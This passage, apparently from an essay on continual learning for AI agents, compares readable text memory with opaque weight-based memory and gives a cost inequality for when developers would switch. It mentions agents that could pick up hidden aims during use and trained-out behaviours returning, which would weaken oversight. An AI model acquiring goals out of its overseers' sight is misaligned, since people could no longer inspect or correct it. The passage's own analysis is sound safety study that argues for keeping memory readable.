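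One reader replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to L × T sequential steps. It can work out an idea in its late layers and write it in a sentence that its early layers can use from then on. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to itself, and to try another when one fails. The reader agreed that current models were bad at this. Another participant sided with Byrnes, arguing that doing so much learning with so few layers would be extremely inefficient.

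The main question is whether any text could let a model use a deep new concept without retraining. Byrnes said nobody had tested this, but cited as indirect evidence reports that models fell back on familiar ideas when the work was very innovative. Those reports are weaker evidence now because they describe earlier models, and AI has since advanced a great deal in mathematics.

The dispute hardly matters for most of the notes described so far. A note such as "The API tests need a local Redis instance" uses only concepts that the model already has. Byrnes's argument is stronger for original research, and perhaps for a large private code base with many interlocking parts, where Byrnes also expects models to struggle. Past experience barely helped in the code-base task in *Continual Learning Bench*, which fits this expectation, but the agent may have been able to read what it needed in the code.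 The reader also narrowed the disagreement by noting that automating AI research may not require concepts as new as linear algebra was, because models have already learned the field's main ideas in training.

Learning through weights has its own difficulties. Chen, Yang and colleagues found in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* that existing methods for moving experience into the weights made models progressively less capable when applied repeatedly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues, however, that workable methods may be closer than most people assume.

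Developers may well combine text memory with training the model's weights. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that updates a text memory of strategies quickly and trains selected experience into the weights less often. People could then read the newest lessons, but not those that remained only in the weights.

### What happens if opaque memory works better

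If memory in weights or vectors proved more capable, developers would have a strong reason to use it. Herd compares an agent that cannot learn on the job to a person with severe amnesia, who would struggle to get work that depends on knowledge. Agents that learn would have a large economic advantage, and by the same reasoning, agents that learn better than their rivals would have one too.

A simple inequality shows when a developer would switch. Let ΔV be the extra profit from opaque memory, Δp the increase in the chance of a serious failure, H the harm such a failure would do, and s the share of that harm that the developer would have to pay for. A developer that considers only its own profits switches when

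ΔV > s · Δp · H.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that opaque memory earns a developer $20 million more than text memory but adds a 1% chance of a failure that does $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so a developer liable for all of it would stay with text. If the developer expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm, its expected cost would be $10 million and it would switch. Competition strengthens the incentive to switch, because a developer that stays with text after a rival has switched also loses customers.

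Those customers would find the extra risk hard to see, because they can count the tasks an agent completes but not the aims it might be picking up. Tests before release would also miss some of the risk. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, points out that a bias or behaviour that a developer has trained out of a model could return through training during use. At present, developers can apply safety measures after a model has finished learning, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls a last-mover advantage. Safety measures lose that advantage if the agent keeps learning during use.

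Text memory has some commercial advantages. Engineers can debug an agent by reading its notes, customers can ask for a record to be deleted, and a company can reuse the same notes with next year's model, whereas it would have to repeat any training it had done on the old one. Opaque memory has to outperform text by enough to outweigh these advantages.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* therefore values any method that shifts the best balance towards text. In the inequality, better text memory lowers ΔV, and greater liability raises s. Text memory seems to have a good deal of room to improve, since the best text-based system in *Continual Learning Bench* captured only a quarter of the available gain.
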